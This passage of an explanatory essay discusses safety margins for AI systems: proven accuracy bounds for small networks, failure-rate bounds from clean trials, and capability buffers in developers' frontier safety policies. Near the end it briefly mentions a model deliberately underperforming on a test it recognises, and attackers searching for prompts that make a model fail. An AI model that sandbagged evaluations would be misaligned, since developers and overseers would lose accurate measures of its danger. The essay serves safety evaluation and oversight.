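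Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and built an idealised network from it. For each pair, their program compares the idealised network's lead with how far its scores can be from the real network's, much as in the 2ε argument. With this method, they proved at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, in a third of the time needed to run every pair. The bound was lower for the other 55 percent, which suggests that the explanation is still incomplete for those networks.

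These proofs took a lot of human work for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single list of features to reconstruct several layers. At each layer, the method multiplies the error so far by that layer's amplification and then adds the layer's own error, as Andric's theorem does. Part of the added error arises because a perceptron's response to several features together differs from the sum of its responses to each one alone.

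The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They obtained an informative bound for a single perceptron layer but not for the whole model. Penalising interactions during training increased the strongest feature's average share of the input to each neuron from 30 to 80 percent, while reconstruction error rose by about 20 percent. This should make future bounds tighter, but according to the paper, the method is not yet practical for large models.

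Defining what to prove may be harder than scaling up the proof. "Output the largest of four numbers" has a right answer for every input, which a computer can check, but nobody has written a definition of "does not help anyone make a pathogen" that a proof could use. Accuracy is also an average, so a bound of 95.3 percent leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences on which the proof has not shown the network to be right, and somebody who wants a wrong answer will look for one there.

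### A failure rate

An auditor can skip the surrogate altogether and count how often the original model does something unacceptable. If it never fails in *n* independent trials, she can reuse the calculation behind the 59 reactor runs, but solve it for the failure rate *p* instead of the number of trials:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

She can then be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than this.

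To allow for differences between the tests and real use, she could apply a factor of ten to the rate.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures in a million uses | With a tenfold factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 10 |

After 30,000 clean trials, she would therefore plan for up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. If the developer can tolerate only 100, she needs 300,000 clean trials. If the failure must not happen even once in a million uses, the factor of ten raises the requirement to at least 30 million trials, and someone or something has to check each one for failure.

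The trials must also be independent. Zhang and colleagues ran 450 checks, which would give an upper bound of 0.7 percent if all were independent, but they tested each of 150 inputs at three sizes of change. Counting each input once raises the bound to 2 percent. Only 50 of the inputs were for GPT-2, so the bound for that model alone is about 6 percent.

A tenfold factor covers a change in the inputs only if the change makes failures at most ten times as common. Suppose a model fails on half of all requests written in scrambled spelling and on nothing else. If one test prompt in 100,000 uses scrambled spelling, there is an 86 percent chance that 30,000 trials will show no failure. If the model then becomes popular with people who write that way, and one real request in 100 uses scrambled spelling, the same model will fail 5,000 times in a million uses. That is 1,000 times its failure rate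 on the test prompts and five times the rate the auditor planned for.

Deliberate search is worse, because an attacker does not draw prompts at random. Even an attacker who simply keeps trying has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 10,000 attempts if each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A tenfold lower failure rate only means that the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which a computer can make overnight. Once a prompt works, other people can copy it, and for them the failure rate may be close to 100 percent, whatever the auditor measured.

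Testing is also an inefficient way to study very rare failures, since most trials don't produce one. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, presents a method for calculating a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any examples. For wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights, the method takes much less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The researchers hope it will eventually help with training where rare events matter most. But networks with random weights are untrained, so the method cannot yet replace trials of a language model.

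### Buffers in frontier safety policies

AI developers already use margins when they test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Their frontier safety policies describe which capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will add if a model acquires them. Because models improve between tests, the policies often include a warning level below the level the developer considers dangerous.

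Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, specified the size of this buffer in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The company aimed to set the warning level so that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. It planned to test its models after every fourfold increase. A model that just missed the warning level in one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, and should still need about 1.5 times that amount (6/4) to reach the dangerous level.

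Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, planned tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after every twofold increase, which reduces how much a model can change between tests. Google DeepMind's framework also set warning levels, which the company later called alert thresholds. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

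Later texts rely more on judgement. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic asked staff to argue in writing that a model was sufficiently far from a dangerous threshold, but did not specify a distance. In May 2025 the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. A third version, from February 2026, added regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models.

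The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires a "safety margin". Developers who sign it must allow for improvements in a model after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and for safeguards that people get around. All three allowances are sensible, and the failure of tests to bring out everything is a model error in the sense used for hangers and reactors. The code does not specify the margin's size or units.

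### Whether a test score has usable units

A margin in effective compute is easier to interpret than a margin in test scores, because six times as much computation is a definite amount. Suppose the warning level on a test is 50 percent of the questions and the dangerous level is 80 percent. The 30-point buffer corresponds to an eightfold increase in compute if the score rises by 10 points with each doubling, but only a twofold increase if the score jumps from 50 to 80 percent in a single doubling. The developer therefore has to know how the score changes with compute, including any sudden jumps, before she reaches that range.

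Better prompts, access to tools or more time to reason can also raise a model's scores without any increase in training compute. If such changes add 20 points after the test, they use up two-thirds of the buffer.

The dangerous level of 80 percent is itself an estimate. A multiple-choice test on virology measures whether a model knows certain facts, but the harm depends on whether the model enables a person to do something she could not do before. A model might score 90 percent and be of little practical use to her, or score 60 percent and supply the one step she was missing. Similarly, NASA measured the depth of erosion in the Shuttle's O-rings without knowing how it was related to failure.

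A developer could justify at least part of a buffer with data. She could check how much earlier models' scores rose in the year after their first test, as people found better ways to use them, and set the buffer above the largest rise. If the increases were 5, 8, 12 and 15 points, a buffer of 20 would have covered all of them. This buffer would resemble NASA's model uncertainty factor, with the advantage of a published record behind it. She would need a different kind of evidence to find out where the danger begins: trials in which people attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the model. Those trials measure something much closer to the harm than test scores do, but they are slow and expensive, and the harmless version may be easier or harder than the real task.

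Even a well-chosen buffer depends on the score reflecting the model's best effort. If a developer adjusts a model until it scores just below the warning level, or if a model deliberately does badly on a test it recognises, the score falls without any reduction in the danger. A wider buffer helps only if it is larger than the error in the score, and there is no reason to expect that in these cases.

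### Useful warning or false precision

Measured against the conditions for a margin to make up for model error, the four quantities fail in different places.

| Condition | Lead of one token | Proven accuracy | Failure rate | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity with a limit | yes, a lead of zero | yes, once someone sets a minimum | yes, once someone sets a maximum | the score is measurable, but the limit is a judgement |
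| Moving away from the limit is always safer | for that token only | on average | if all failures are equally serious | usually, if the score is honest |
| Error bounded on the inputs that will occur | not usefully for large models | for very small networks | only if use resembles the tests | no |
| The modelled failure is the real one | no, the harm is in the whole answer | only for tasks with an exact definition | only for failures that testers recognise | only for the routes to harm that the test covers |
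| Nobody selects for the error | not needed if the bound covers every input | fails if someone chooses the inputs | fails under attack | fails if anyone games the test |

The best argument for using such margins anyway is that a warning level that is too low does much less harm than having none. If the level is too low, a developer adds safeguards a few months before she needs them, but without one she may find out that a model is dangerous only after millions of people have access to it. Even an inaccurate buffer can prevent this if it makes her act earlier than she otherwise would. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 is an example of a threshold working this way despite real doubt about where the model stood.

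A change in a rough margin can also be informative, as it is for an ageing weapon. If one model scores 25 points below the warning level and its successor scores 5 points below it on the same test, the developer learns that the margin has shrunk by 20 points, even if the level is in the wrong place.

Proofs have the further advantage of erring only in the safe direction. A researcher who misunderstands how a network works may publish a convincing diagram, but she will not get a high proven accuracy from her explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare several ways of explaining neural networks in *Evaluating Explanations* and consider compact proofs promising, partly because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. (Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement networks.)

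Critics can reply that putting a number on a guess makes it look like engineering. The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 had no derivation either, but it was supported by years of undamaged aircraft. Nobody has a comparable record for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If a model reaches a warning level and no disaster follows, the buffer may have been adequate, or perhaps nobody tried to misuse the model. A reader who sees "sixfold" next to "95 percent confidence" in a safety report cannot tell that one figure came from a calculation and the other from a discussion. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly, and a margin that looks generous makes people less likely to prepare for such a failure.

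This criticism is strongest when a developer uses the margin to justify reducing safeguards. Thirty thousand clean trials are a poor reason to remove a filter that blocks requests about pathogens, because the sample did not include the people the filter is meant to stop. The criticism has much less force against a warning level that only adds safeguards. If the buffer behind that level is wrong by a factor of three, the developer may waste some money or get less warning than hoped, but keeps all the protection already in place.
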